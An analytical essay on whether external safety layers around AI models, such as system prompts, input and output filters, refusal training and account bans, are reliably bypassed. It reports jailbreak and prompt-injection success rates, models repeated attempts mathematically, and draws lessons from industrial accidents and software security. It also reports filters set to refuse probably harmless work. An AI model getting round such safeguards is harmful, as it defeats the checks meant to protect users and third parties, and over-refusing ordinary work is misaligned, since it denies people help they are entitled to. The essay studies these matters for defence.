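# Are external safety constraints on AI systems reliably bypassed? The evidence and the history of safety layers

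## What a safety layer is and what counts as a reliable bypass

An external safety layer is a protection that a developer adds around an AI model without changing the model itself. Most of these models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from enormous collections of text, and some of what they learn would help a person break into a computer, run a fraud or make a weapon. Companies that sell access to them therefore add standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, and systems that suspend abusive accounts. People have been getting past these protections since ChatGPT appeared. There is disagreement about how often they succeed, how much effort it takes, and whether a different kind of protection would hold better, partly because people use the word "bypass" to mean different things.

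A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its developer meant to prevent. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most or all harmful requests in a domain. In a prompt injection, an attacker, usually someone other than the user, plants instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and the model reads and follows them while working for the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, also counts a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions as "direct" prompt injection, which is hard to tell apart from a jailbreak. Red-teaming is an authorised attack on a system by its developer, a government institute or a hired firm to find weaknesses before someone else does.

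### One request through a chatbot

Suppose a user asks a commercial chatbot to write ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Products differ, but Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough about theirs that we can follow the request from stage to stage.

The model receives the request together with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions from the company that runs the product. The system prompt is just more text for the model to read, so it cannot block anything and works only as far as the model follows it. It does help with plain harmful requests. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and found that the model handled these requests better with the safety instructions in its own app's system prompt than through developer access with no system prompt. The company also uses system prompts for quick repairs. When a model released in June 2026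 had problems with child safety, Anthropic largely dealt with them by editing the system prompt and left the fix in training for later releases. System prompts do much worse against people who are trying to bypass them. Sander Schulhoff reports in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that defensive instructions like these "did not work at all" in HackAPrompt, the worldwide prompt-injection competition he ran in 2023.

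The next layer is the input filter. A filter is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that blocks inputs or outputs it classifies as harmful. An input filter has only the user's side of the conversation to work from, but it can stop the ransomware request before the main model starts to respond. On Claude Fable 5, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the user then gets a notice and a weaker model takes over the request. Some filters respond more mildly. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that react to suspected malware by adding instructions to the system prompt. Filters miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones, so Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's to block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, but it means that programmers and security staff have some of their ordinary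 work refused.

If the filter lets the request pass, the model may still refuse it. After the main training run, developers use refusal training to teach a model to turn down harmful requests. The model processes the whole conversation, so it can respond to an intention that shows only across several messages, but it can withhold only its own help.

An output filter then checks the reply to catch harmful answers to requests that looked innocent. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs a fast classifier over every conversation and passes those that touch on hacking or on biological and chemical risks to a slower reasoning model, which can block the reply. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) points out that ordinary output filters are separate models with no access to what happens inside the main one, so an injected instruction has already affected the main model by the time they check its response.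 A filter can still block harmful text, such as ransomware code, but it cannot undo the harm if an agent has already sent a victim's files somewhere. OpenAI partly addresses this with a classifier that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. If these suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply for a separate check.

Account review works on a longer timescale. Anthropic's systems summarize individual interactions to detect misuse that is visible only in aggregate, which can lead to a warning or the loss of the account. OpenAI can also switch a suspicious account to a stricter refusal setting. Account review is the stage best suited to detecting a user who has split a harmful project into many harmless-looking requests, but it cannot undo answers the user has already read.

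### Added, trained in or structural

Developers add the system prompt, filters and account enforcement around the model, while refusal training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A third kind of safety layer, the structural constraint, is a property of the system's design that makes a harmful act impossible because the system lacks the knowledge, permission or connection the act needs. For example, an email assistant that has permission to read mail but not to send it cannot forward a user's correspondence to a thief, even if it tries to follow an injected instruction to do so. Industrial interlocks apply the same idea by keeping a machine from running while its guard is open.

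Researchers draw the line between internal and external safeguards in different places. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) groups learned classifiers with safety training as "intrinsic" guardrails, which shape what a model is disposed to do, and reserves "external" for guardrails that limit what an agent can do whatever its dispositions. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers robots and other agents with bodies, treats safety training and safety reminders in the prompt as internal and detectors around the agent as external. The same filter can therefore be intrinsic in one scheme and external in the other. Sorting by location is natural for an engineer installing a safeguard, but for bypasses it matters more whether the safeguard depends on a learned judgement about text. Filters and trained refusals both depend on such a judgement, while withholding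 a permission from an agent does not.

That is also why refusal training is a disputed middle case. It is part of the model, and a user of a hosted chatbot cannot simply remove it, but it leaves the underlying knowledge in place. OpenAI tests its models' dangerous abilities partly on "helpful-only" versions, which do not refuse, and it trained Astra with an adjustable refusal boundary that the company can tighten for accounts it considers risky. The same model can therefore refuse more or less often while its knowledge stays the same, and a jailbreak only has to overcome the refusals. But training can make refusals much harder to overcome. On a fixed set of adversarial prompts about high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and Astra refused 97.3%. The comparison favors Astra, because OpenAI's attacker programs designed those prompts to beat earlier models, but the choice of prompts alone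 is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

How people classify refusal training can decide the argument before they look at any evidence. Those who regard it as built-in safety will count each jailbreak of it against built-in safety, while those who regard it as a superficial layer over a dangerous model will count the same jailbreak against added layers.

### The thesis in its strongest form

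The case against external safety layers rests on two claims. The first is that a persistent attacker will eventually find an input that gets past whatever filters and instructions a developer puts around a model. The second is that structural requirements are harder to bypass, because they don't depend on a judgement that an attacker could mislead.

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a proof in May 2026 in which he argues that, for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get past them all. Schulhoff reaches the same conclusion from practical experience. "AI Guardrails don't work," he writes, and he gives several reasons. Vendors test their filters on fixed lists of attacks that people wrote for other models. When he and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic attacked such defences with methods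 that adapt to them, the defences broke. There are also so many possible prompts that a filter which catches 99% of attacks still misses more than anyone could test. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the difficulty of finding a successful prompt depends less on how many exist than on how common they are among the prompts an attacker would think of trying.

On the claim about structure, Schulhoff advises companies to set the permissions on their data correctly and to run untrusted code in a sandbox, a closed environment with no access to anything valuable. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) similarly argues that safety inside the model improves typical behaviour but "cannot replace non-bypassable enforcement at execution time". That enforcement runs outside the model and independently of it. A constraint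 is therefore not weak just because it is external, as long as it holds whatever the model produces.

The claim about structure also has limits. When the harm is text, such as instructions for a weapon, the chatbot needs only permission to write, and the only structural remedy is for the model not to have the knowledge. And many useful agents need the dangerous permission. For example, an assistant that reads and answers mail must be able to send it.

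### Four meanings of "reliably bypassed"

A person who says that a protection is reliably bypassed may mean that a bypass exists, that it works repeatedly, that it takes little effort or money, or that ordinary users can do it. If ordinary users get past a filter every day without effort or expense, then a bypass exists, but the existence of a bypass is only weak evidence for the other three claims.

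Two models can both have repeatable bypasses that take very different amounts of effort to find. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. It also compares two models released six months apart. The attacks on them worked about equally well once found, but finding the one for the later model took roughly 40 times as much expert effort. The effort required does not always rise over time. In April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

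How reliable a bypass appears depends on how the answers are graded. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeatedly sent a model the same harmful requests, word for word. Repetition succeeded on 100% of the requests when any answer without refusal phrases counted as a success, 50% when a second model graded the content of the answers, and 42% in an informal reading by hand. Even by the lowest figure, a model that refuses a request once may still give a harmful answer when asked again.

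Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Cisco researchers got past the safety filters of major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. Five messages take little effort, but professionals wrote them, so the result doesn't show that the bypass is easy for everyone. A technique that took specialists months to find can also become available to anyone on the day somebody posts it. For this reason, the draft severity scale that Anthropic published in the summer of 2026 scores "ease of weaponization" (the work of turning a known technique into an attack) separately from "discoverability" (the difficulty of getting hold of it). CNAS proposes a similar axis called diffusion. Both scales take the existence of jailbreaks as given and award no points for it alone.

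Even an easy, repeatable bypass may yield nothing useful, and a dispute in June 2026 centered on this point. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government placed export controls on it because Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it took the model offline for everyone until July 1. It later found that every older and weaker model it tested could produce the same demonstration, and it therefore calls the bypass minor. Anthropic is an interested party, and CNAS, writing while the model was still offline, described the severity as contested. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator also published what he presented as a successful jailbreak of Fable 5. A company spokesperson disputed this, telling SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak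 would have to get past the core safeguards and deliver meaningful help.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Much of the distance between "a bypass exists" and "attackers get through" is a matter of counting. Let p be the chance that a single try succeeds. The try fails with chance 1 − p, and if the tries are independent, n of them all fail with chance (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

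1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a filter stops 99% of attempts, so that p is 1%, an attacker has even odds of getting through at least once in 69 tries, a 63% chance in 100 and a 95% chance in 300. Cutting p to 0.1% lowers the chance in 100 tries to about 10%, but it reaches 63% again in 1,000. A better filter takes longer to bypass, but an attacker who can keep trying indefinitely will eventually succeed unless p is exactly zero.

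An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. OpenAI reports that in a prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent and all the scenarios equally hard, the chance of success per attempt would be about 0.6% for Astra and 2.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

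Using several layers in series lowers the chance that an attack gets through, but how much depends on whether the layers fail on the same attacks. If two layers each let 1% of attacks through and their failures are unrelated, one attack in 10,000 passes both, and an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 1% chance of success. If the same inputs fool both, the second layer adds nothing, and the chance over 100 tries is still 63%, as it would be with one layer. OpenAI says it trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them.

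Account bans limit n, the number of tries. Suppose that each try has a 1% chance of success and that each failure has a 10% chance of getting the account banned. An account then lasts about nine tries on average before it succeeds or is banned, and the chance that success comes first is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10), or about 9%. With ten accounts, the attacker's chance of at least one success rises to 62%, so the effect of a ban depends on how hard it is to open another account. Anthropic lists defences against fraudulent sign-ups among its safeguards. Bans do more against someone who needs many successes. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, and it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction" along the way. Bans do little against prompt injection, where the account belongs to the victim. They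 also can't stop someone from using an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it themselves.

Real attempts are seldom independent. VentureBeat cited figures from Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 4.6 for a prompt injection against the model as it operated a graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 78% by the eighth attempt and be nearly 100% long before the 200th. The measured rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same attack failed all 200 times.

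A likely reason for the shortfall is that some targets are harder to break than others. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) develops this point for attacks that try many variations of a request. If half of all requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do, the average is 1% per try, yet 100 tries on each request break only 43% of them, and no number of tries will break more than half. This kind of variation always makes the result lower than the formula gives for the average p. However, the formula gives too low a figure for an attacker who studies each refusal and rewrites the next attempt, because that attacker's p grows with practice.

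## Lessons from industrial safety: guards, interlocks and safer design

Chemical engineers were arguing in the 1970s that protections built into a system are preferable to protections added around it. Experience since then with factories, chemical plants and medical machines has provided evidence for and against this view.

### Removing the hazard

In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. It prompted Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, to give a 1977 lecture titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Conventional thinking at the time centred on safety devices, according to tce's *Chemical Engineers Who Changed the World* (2012). Kletz wanted companies to ask first whether they needed the dangerous material at all. According to a 2012 article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), he proposed eliminating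 hazards where feasible instead of relying on safety systems and procedures to manage them. Engineers now call this inherently safer design.

AIChE lists four ways to make a design safer. A company can keep less of a dangerous substance on site, replace it with a safer one, use it in a milder form, or simplify the process so that people have fewer chances to make mistakes. Alfred Nobel chose a milder form when he absorbed nitroglycerine in an inert material to make dynamite. Building a village on high ground is also a safer design, because the village needs no dikes. Safer designs can also be cheaper, since a plant that holds less material needs smaller equipment.

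Safety engineers usually rank Kletz's approach first. They try to remove the hazard, then to put a guard between the hazard and people, and only then to rely on rules, training and warnings. Measures further down the list depend more on what people do every day. A chemical that is not on the site cannot escape, whatever the staff do. A relief valve needs maintenance, and a rule works only if people remember it when they are in a hurry. In AI, leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model removes the hazard, a filter is a guard, and a system prompt is close to a rule.

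Engineers use the ranking to decide what to try first. It doesn't imply that guards fail, and engineers often have to rely on them because the hazard, such as a saw's blade, is what makes the machine useful.

### Why workers defeat machine guards

A guard protects people only while it is in place and working. In the early 2000s German accident insurers suspected that workers were disabling many guards, but their accident statistics did not record tampering, so their federation, the HVBG, sponsored a study. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) draws on 940 short questionnaires, about 65% from inspectors and company safety specialists and the rest from other people on training courses. On average, respondents estimated that workers had defeated almost 37% of the protective devices on machines. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of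 machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) splits that figure into 14% defeated permanently and 23% temporarily. Nobody counted the devices, so these figures are impressions. The companies' own safety specialists gave a lower estimate, just under a third.

When inspectors found a defeated device in a metalworking firm, they also filled in a longer questionnaire, with the machine's operator where possible. They documented 202 cases. Every machine in this sample had a defeated device, so the sample can't show how common tampering is, but it gives a good picture of why people do it.

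Most of the reasons for defeating safety devices had to do with getting the work done. In the short questionnaire, 43% of the reasons people gave concerned saving time, pressure to perform or raising output. In the inspected cases, about a quarter of the operators said defeating the device made the work faster or more productive, and about as many said it let them see what the machine was doing. In more than 9% of cases, the job required defeating the device. Where workers had defeated a device to run the machine automatically or set it up, 30 to 40% of the machines had no safe way to do the task with the device working.

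Defeating a device was also easy. It took 12 minutes on average, and in about three quarters of cases the worker did not have to make or buy a tool or key. Most of the machines were fairly modern, with 58% dating from 1995 or later. In 19 cases the manufacturer's own service staff had shown the customer how to do it, and nearly 60% of the firms tolerated the practice. Operators had come to think of it as fairly harmless, rating the danger at 2.5 on average on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), while inspectors rated it at 4.2. When workers defeated a device for a special task, they left it that way for normal production in more than two thirds of cases.

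Most of these workers defeated guards because the guards obstructed their work. A stronger lock would have made that harder but would not have removed the reason for doing it. An AI filter that refuses legitimate requests gives ordinary users a similar reason to look for a way around it. The comparison fits open-weight models better than hosted chatbots. A machine operator has physical access to the guard and can often remove a switch with a screwdriver. Someone running an open-weight model is in a similar position, while a user of a hosted chatbot has to get past filters that stay in place.

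### Bhopal, 1984

Seven years after Kletz's lecture, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary, released more than 40 tons of toxic methyl isocyanate (MIC) gas over the poor neighbourhoods around it. MIC, an intermediate in making the pesticides, boils at 39°C and gives off heat when it reacts with water. According to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, the design called for keeping the stored volume to a minimum. On the night of the accident, the plant had a large quantity of MIC in storage even though it was not producing any.

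Several added protections were meant to stop a leak from the tank from reaching the town. Refrigeration was supposed to keep the MIC at 0°C or below, so that any reaction would be slow, and an alarm was supposed to warn the staff if the temperature rose. If gas left the tank, a scrubber was supposed to neutralize it with a caustic solution, a flare tower to burn what remained, and a curtain of water to react with anything that still escaped.

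The plant lost these protections one after another. According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin (1985), a journal on industrial accidents, the refrigeration stopped in June 1984, after which the MIC was at roughly 15 to 20°C. Staff disconnected the temperature alarm and never reset it for the higher temperature. On October 23 they put the scrubber's pump on standby, so someone would have to start it by hand. The flare tower was out of service because of a corroded pipe.

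Late on December 2, water got into the tank. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), in its *Lessons Learned Database*, leaves open whether the cause was a mistake or sabotage. At about 11 p.m. an operator noticed the pressure rising, and shortly after midnight a safety valve opened. The scrubber was switched off but may still have neutralized some of the gas, because its liquid was warm the next morning, according to the US National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012). The water curtain reached 10 metres, but the scrubber's stack was 30 metres tall (Loss Prevention Bulletin, 2019). The National Research Council reports that close to 3,800 people died immediately. IChemE gives an official toll of 2,153 and mentions unofficial estimates above 16,000.

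Bhopal supports Kletz's main point, since gas that the plant had not stored could not have escaped. It is weaker evidence about how well added protections work, because most of them were off. The scrubber could not have coped with so much gas even if it had been running. Refrigeration would have slowed the reaction and might have given the staff time to respond. Union Carbide's West Virginia plant, which had a similar design, never let its MIC get warmer than 5°C.

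The National Research Council traces the failures to management, including neglected inspection findings, reduced staffing and poor maintenance. According to JPT, the plant was also on its last production run before the company closed it for good. Added layers of protection are easy to cut because they cost money every day and seem to do nothing, a weakness that a smaller stock of MIC would not have had.

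### The Therac-25, 1985 to 1987

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, is evidence against a simple preference for integrated protection. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had earlier helped to build the Therac-20, which added a computer to an existing machine for convenience and kept the machine's independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, explain that AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start and gave software many of the jobs that hardware interlocks had done before. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven Therac-25s, which gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987.

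The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it hit a target with an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one used for electron treatment. A cone-shaped filter then weakened and evened out the X-rays. If the machine ran with the beam at that strength and the filter out of position, the dose was enormous. The computer turned a table to move the right parts into place and also checked the table's position. No separate device stopped the beam if the computer got the position wrong.

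In March 1986 an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. The program took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and it could miss a change made during that time and go on to the next step. The patient was due to receive 180 rads. Later simulations suggest that he got between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. The console displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose that was far too low, because the radiation had overwhelmed the instruments measuring it. The operator pressed the key to proceed, which was the normal response because the machine often stopped for no serious reason. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The patient died of complications five months later. In April the same error killed a second patient at the same hospital.

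The Therac-20 contained this error too. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began to practise on one, sometimes three times a week. After the deaths in Texas, he worked out that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings were triggering the same fault. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance in Chicago. The two machines shared a fault but only the Therac-20 had independent hardware protection, a clean comparison that accident investigations seldom offer.

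In making safety more integrated, AECL had removed the check that did not depend on the software. The old interlocks were structural constraints external to the software, and they protected patients because they kept the beam off whatever the software commanded. In 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation, and it required a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that cut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse. Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on one bug, since fixing each flaw as it turned up had not made the machine safe and "there will always be another bug".

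### Multiplying the layers

Chemical engineers use a method called layers of protection analysis to estimate how much safety several protections provide together. They start with how often a dangerous event begins and multiply by the chance that each protection fails when the plant needs it. Suppose that a tank overheats once every ten years and that three protections stand between the overheating and a release, each of which fails one time in ten. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

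0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one in a thousand, and a release happens about once in 10,000 years. This is the attraction of defence in depth: three mediocre protections can add up to a very good one.

Suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause, such as a power cut, that disables all three at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Each layer still fails one time in ten, but the shared cause alone now defeats all three one time in a hundred. With the separate failures included, the chance that all three fail is about 1.07%, and a release happens about once in 930 years. Simply multiplying the three failure rates therefore understates the risk by a factor of more than ten. Adding a fourth layer that the shared cause also disables would lower the chance of a release only to about 1.01%. Adding a layer that fails for different reasons would help more.

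At Bhopal the shared cause was how the company ran the plant. The refrigeration and the scrubber were both off for the 40 days before the accident. If each had been off for a tenth of the year for unrelated reasons, they would have been off together for fewer than four days.

AECL's figures for the Therac-25 were even less realistic. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch, changed the design, and told hospitals that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Leveson and Turner suggest that this figure may have come from multiplying the switch's failure rate by those of the other interlocks. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed strange burns that winter, the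 claimed improvement was one reason the hospital did not suspect its machine. The medical physicist there said so in a report after a second patient received an overdose.

A backup can also lose its independence later. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective after 30 years, Leveson observed that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. AI filters can have the same problem if developers train them on the same examples or build them from the same model.

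### Accidents and attackers

Lessons from factory safety transfer to AI less reliably than they may seem to. *You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, a 2026 opinion piece, compares filters and red-teaming to inspectors at the end of an assembly line, who catch some defects but do nothing to prevent them. The piece promotes a technology that is supposed to work inside the model instead. Its comparison with inspection is reasonable but limited, because it leaves out deliberate attempts to get past the safeguards.

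The hospital in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 over two years before its first serious accident. After the second, its physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to reproduce the malfunction. With some practice, he could type fast enough to trigger it at will. An attacker could have done the same, and the two years without a serious accident would have been no guide to that risk. A failure rate from ordinary use is an average over whatever circumstances happen to come up, but an attacker can choose the circumstances that cause a failure. Multiplying the failure rates of several layers is also unreliable against an attacker, because someone who has found a way past one layer can keep using it while working on the next.

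Workers who defeat machine guards are a better model for attackers than accidents are, because they look for the weak point on purpose. Most of them find one within minutes. However, their employers, who are supposed to be the defenders, often approve.

The industrial record is also biased towards failures, because a protection that works usually leaves nothing to investigate. On the Therac-20, the protection left blown fuses, but nobody connected these with a dangerous fault until patients had died on a different machine. Even serious harm often goes unrecorded. Leveson and Turner cite a study by congressional auditors that found the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

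Nearly all the examples in the opinion piece, including the Boeing 737 MAX and thalidomide, are disasters. A fair comparison between added and built-in protection would require data on how often each kind faced a hazard and how often it failed, but accident investigations mostly cover failures. This bias can also hide the successes of inherently safer design, because a company that decides not to store a chemical has no accidents or near misses with it to report.

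Surveys of machines in normal use avoid part of this problem, because they include guards on machines that have never hurt anyone. Between 2020 and 2022 the HVBG's successor, the DGUV, asked 839 people, most of them safety professionals, about tampering. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports their average estimate, which was that safeguards had been defeated on 27.2% of machines. Most respondents (57%) thought tampering had declined, but the new estimate can't be compared directly with the earlier 37%, because the earlier survey asked about protective devices, not machines, and concentrated on metalworking. In wood and metalworking firms, the new estimate was 39.6% of machines.

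The kind of protection made a large difference. Of the respondents, 45.4% said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as doors with interlock switches, while 14.9% said the same of light barriers, pressure-sensitive mats and two-hand controls. A light barrier stops the machine when a hand or body breaks the beam, and otherwise doesn't get in the way. It is an added protection like the guard door, but workers have less reason to disable it.

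This is a good record of staying in use, but it does not measure how many injuries the devices prevent. The survey's evidence on injuries is indirect and covers safeguards in general. Where managers tolerated tampering, 36.8% of respondents knew of an accident caused by it, compared with 17.9% where managers did not. This suggests that working safeguards prevent accidents, although firms that tolerate tampering are probably careless in other ways too. The DGUV also recruited respondents through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, so people interested in the subject were more likely to answer.

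A light barrier cannot replace every guard either. Apfeld and colleagues point out that some solid guards also protect workers from parts that fly out of the machine, which a beam of light cannot stop.

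## Lessons from computer security: add-on protection and protection by design

Computer security has a longer record of deliberate attack than industrial safety does. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same large computers, and set up a panel to study the risks. The panel's report, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), begins by distinguishing accidental disclosure from deliberate attack. Security professionals told the panel that shared computers disclosed secrets by accident less often than people handling paper documents did. The panel was more worried about a "malicious user", someone with legitimate access who writes programs to get at other people's data. Virtually no system on the market offered any protection against such a user.

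### The reference monitor

Attackers had already penetrated systems whose makers had "added on" security or claimed to have fixed every known bug. Anderson blames most of these break-ins on weak access controls inside the operating system and on its inability to isolate a hostile user. Operating systems of the time had 100,000 instructions or more, and most of that code had unrestricted access to memory. A mistake almost anywhere could give an attacker control of the whole machine, and nobody could check that much code. Limiting users to a simple query language reduced the danger, but they could still look for flaws by entering nonsensical commands.

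The panel's remedy was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks whether the person running it has permission for that kind of use, such as reading or writing. Anderson requires the monitor to be tamper-proof, to run every time, even for the operating system's own actions, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test.

If a user without clearance runs a program that tries to open a secret file, the monitor checks the user's permissions and denies access. The program's purpose and its author's skill make no difference, because the monitor never examines the program's code. A filter in its place would have to read the code and predict whether the program was malicious.

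The reference monitor, like the Therac-20's interlocks, shows that a safeguard can be both external and structural. The permissions still have to be right, because the monitor cannot detect when a permitted action is a bad idea.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) turned ideas like these into design principles that engineers still use. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Designers should be suspicious of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. Least privilege means giving every program and user only the permissions that the job requires. This limits the damage when something else goes wrong, so it is useful even to a designer who expects the other protections to fail.

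Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, that a system should refuse access unless a rule allows it, applies most directly to filters. They defend it by considering what happens when the designer makes a mistake. If a list of permitted actions is missing an entry, the system turns away a legitimate user, who complains, and somebody fixes the list, whereas a gap in a list of forbidden actions lets an intruder in and may leave no sign. AI filters mostly work like lists of forbidden actions, since they pass whatever they do not classify as harmful. Their users report wrongful refusals, but someone who gets a dangerous answer has no reason to report it.

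Saltzer and Schroeder did not claim that good design would be enough. By 1975, testers had broken into many general-purpose systems, and even systems designed with security as an important goal had flaws that let users bypass the controls. No complete method existed for building a large system without such flaws.

### Two answers to SQL injection

Many websites keep their records in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. When a customer types a surname into a search box, a carelessly written site pastes the surname into the text of a command and sends the command to the database. SQL uses an apostrophe to mark the end of a piece of text, so a customer called O'Brien can break the command by accident. In an attack called SQL injection, someone deliberately ends the text early and adds a command that retrieves other customers' records.

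One defense against SQL injection is a web application firewall, which sits in front of a site and compares each request with patterns typical of attacks. These patterns only approximate how the database will interpret the text, and the same SQL command can be written in many ways, so an attacker can keep rewriting it until no pattern matches. Stricter patterns block more legitimate users. A rule against apostrophes blocks the name O'Brien, and a rule against SQL keywords such as "select" and "union" can block ordinary English text.

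A site can also clean the input by removing or neutralizing suspicious characters. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, says that cleaning may stop some attacks but is "brittle", hard to enforce at scale and can often be bypassed. The alert gives no bypass rate and does not assess firewalls, but firewalls share the basic weakness because they also try to recognize an attack from its text.

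The other answer is a parameterised query. The programmer writes the command in advance, with a placeholder for the surname. The database works out the structure of the command before it receives the surname, so it can only compare the surname with those in its records. If an attacker enters a command instead, the database searches for a customer with that text as a surname. O'Brien can use the site normally.

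SQL injection is possible because the database receives commands and data as a single piece of text. The parameterised query separates them, which is why it removes the whole class of flaw for every query that uses it, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. (Language models also read instructions and data as one stream of text, and some developers are trying to build a similar separation into AI agents.)

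A placeholder can stand for a value, such as a surname, but not for other parts of a command, such as the column to sort by. Programmers have to handle those another way, usually by accepting only names from a fixed list. A bigger problem is that parameterised queries protect nothing if programmers don't use them. MySQL, a popular database, introduced the technique in 2004. Critics were calling SQL injection an "unforgivable" flaw by 2007, and it was still on lists of the most dangerous and most stubborn software weaknesses in 2023. That year a criminal group called Cl0p exploited SQL injection flaws in a file-transfer product made by Progress. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) cites a count of 2,769 organizations and almost 95 million people affected.

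Those attacks show how long a good structural fix can go unused, but they are poor evidence against parameterised queries. CISA and the FBI want manufacturers to make the safe method the default in their programming tools and to check each code change for departures from it. That would take the choice away from individual programmers, who might skip the safe method when in a hurry.

### Memory-safe languages on Android

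Google's Android operating system provides unusually good data on what happens when developers start to eliminate a class of flaw by design. In the programming languages C and C++, programmers must track which memory a program may use. If the program writes past the end of a block of memory, or keeps using a block after releasing it, an attacker can often exploit the mistake to take control of the program. *Secure by Design* (2024), a Google paper, traces the first report of these flaws to Anderson's work in 1972 and says they are still a leading cause of vulnerabilities in code written in such languages.

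Java, Kotlin and Rust are memory-safe languages, which prevent most of these mistakes. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects code that breaks its rules about which parts of a program may use a piece of memory and when. Other checks take place while the program runs, such as whether it is reading past the end of a list.

The industry had spent decades on added protections before Google made the change. Companies patched flaws after someone found them, added defenses that made flaws harder to exploit, and searched for flaws by feeding programs huge amounts of random input. Google (2024) credits all three with real improvements. But each imposed a continuing burden, and researchers still found vulnerabilities in code that had been extensively tested with random input.

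Around 2019 the Android team began to move new development to memory-safe languages, leaving most of the old code in place. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Their number fell too. Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024) gives 223 for 2019 and a projected 36 for 2024, a drop of 84%. These figures imply that all other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 to about 114. Because the improvement was concentrated in the kind of flaw that the new languages prevent, it is hard to explain by a general improvement in Android's security.

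It may seem odd that the number fell so far while most of the code was still in unsafe languages. Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities are concentrated in new code, because people gradually find and fix the ones in old code. If a vulnerability survives for λ years on average, and the survival times follow an exponential distribution, the share still present after t years is

e^(−t/λ).

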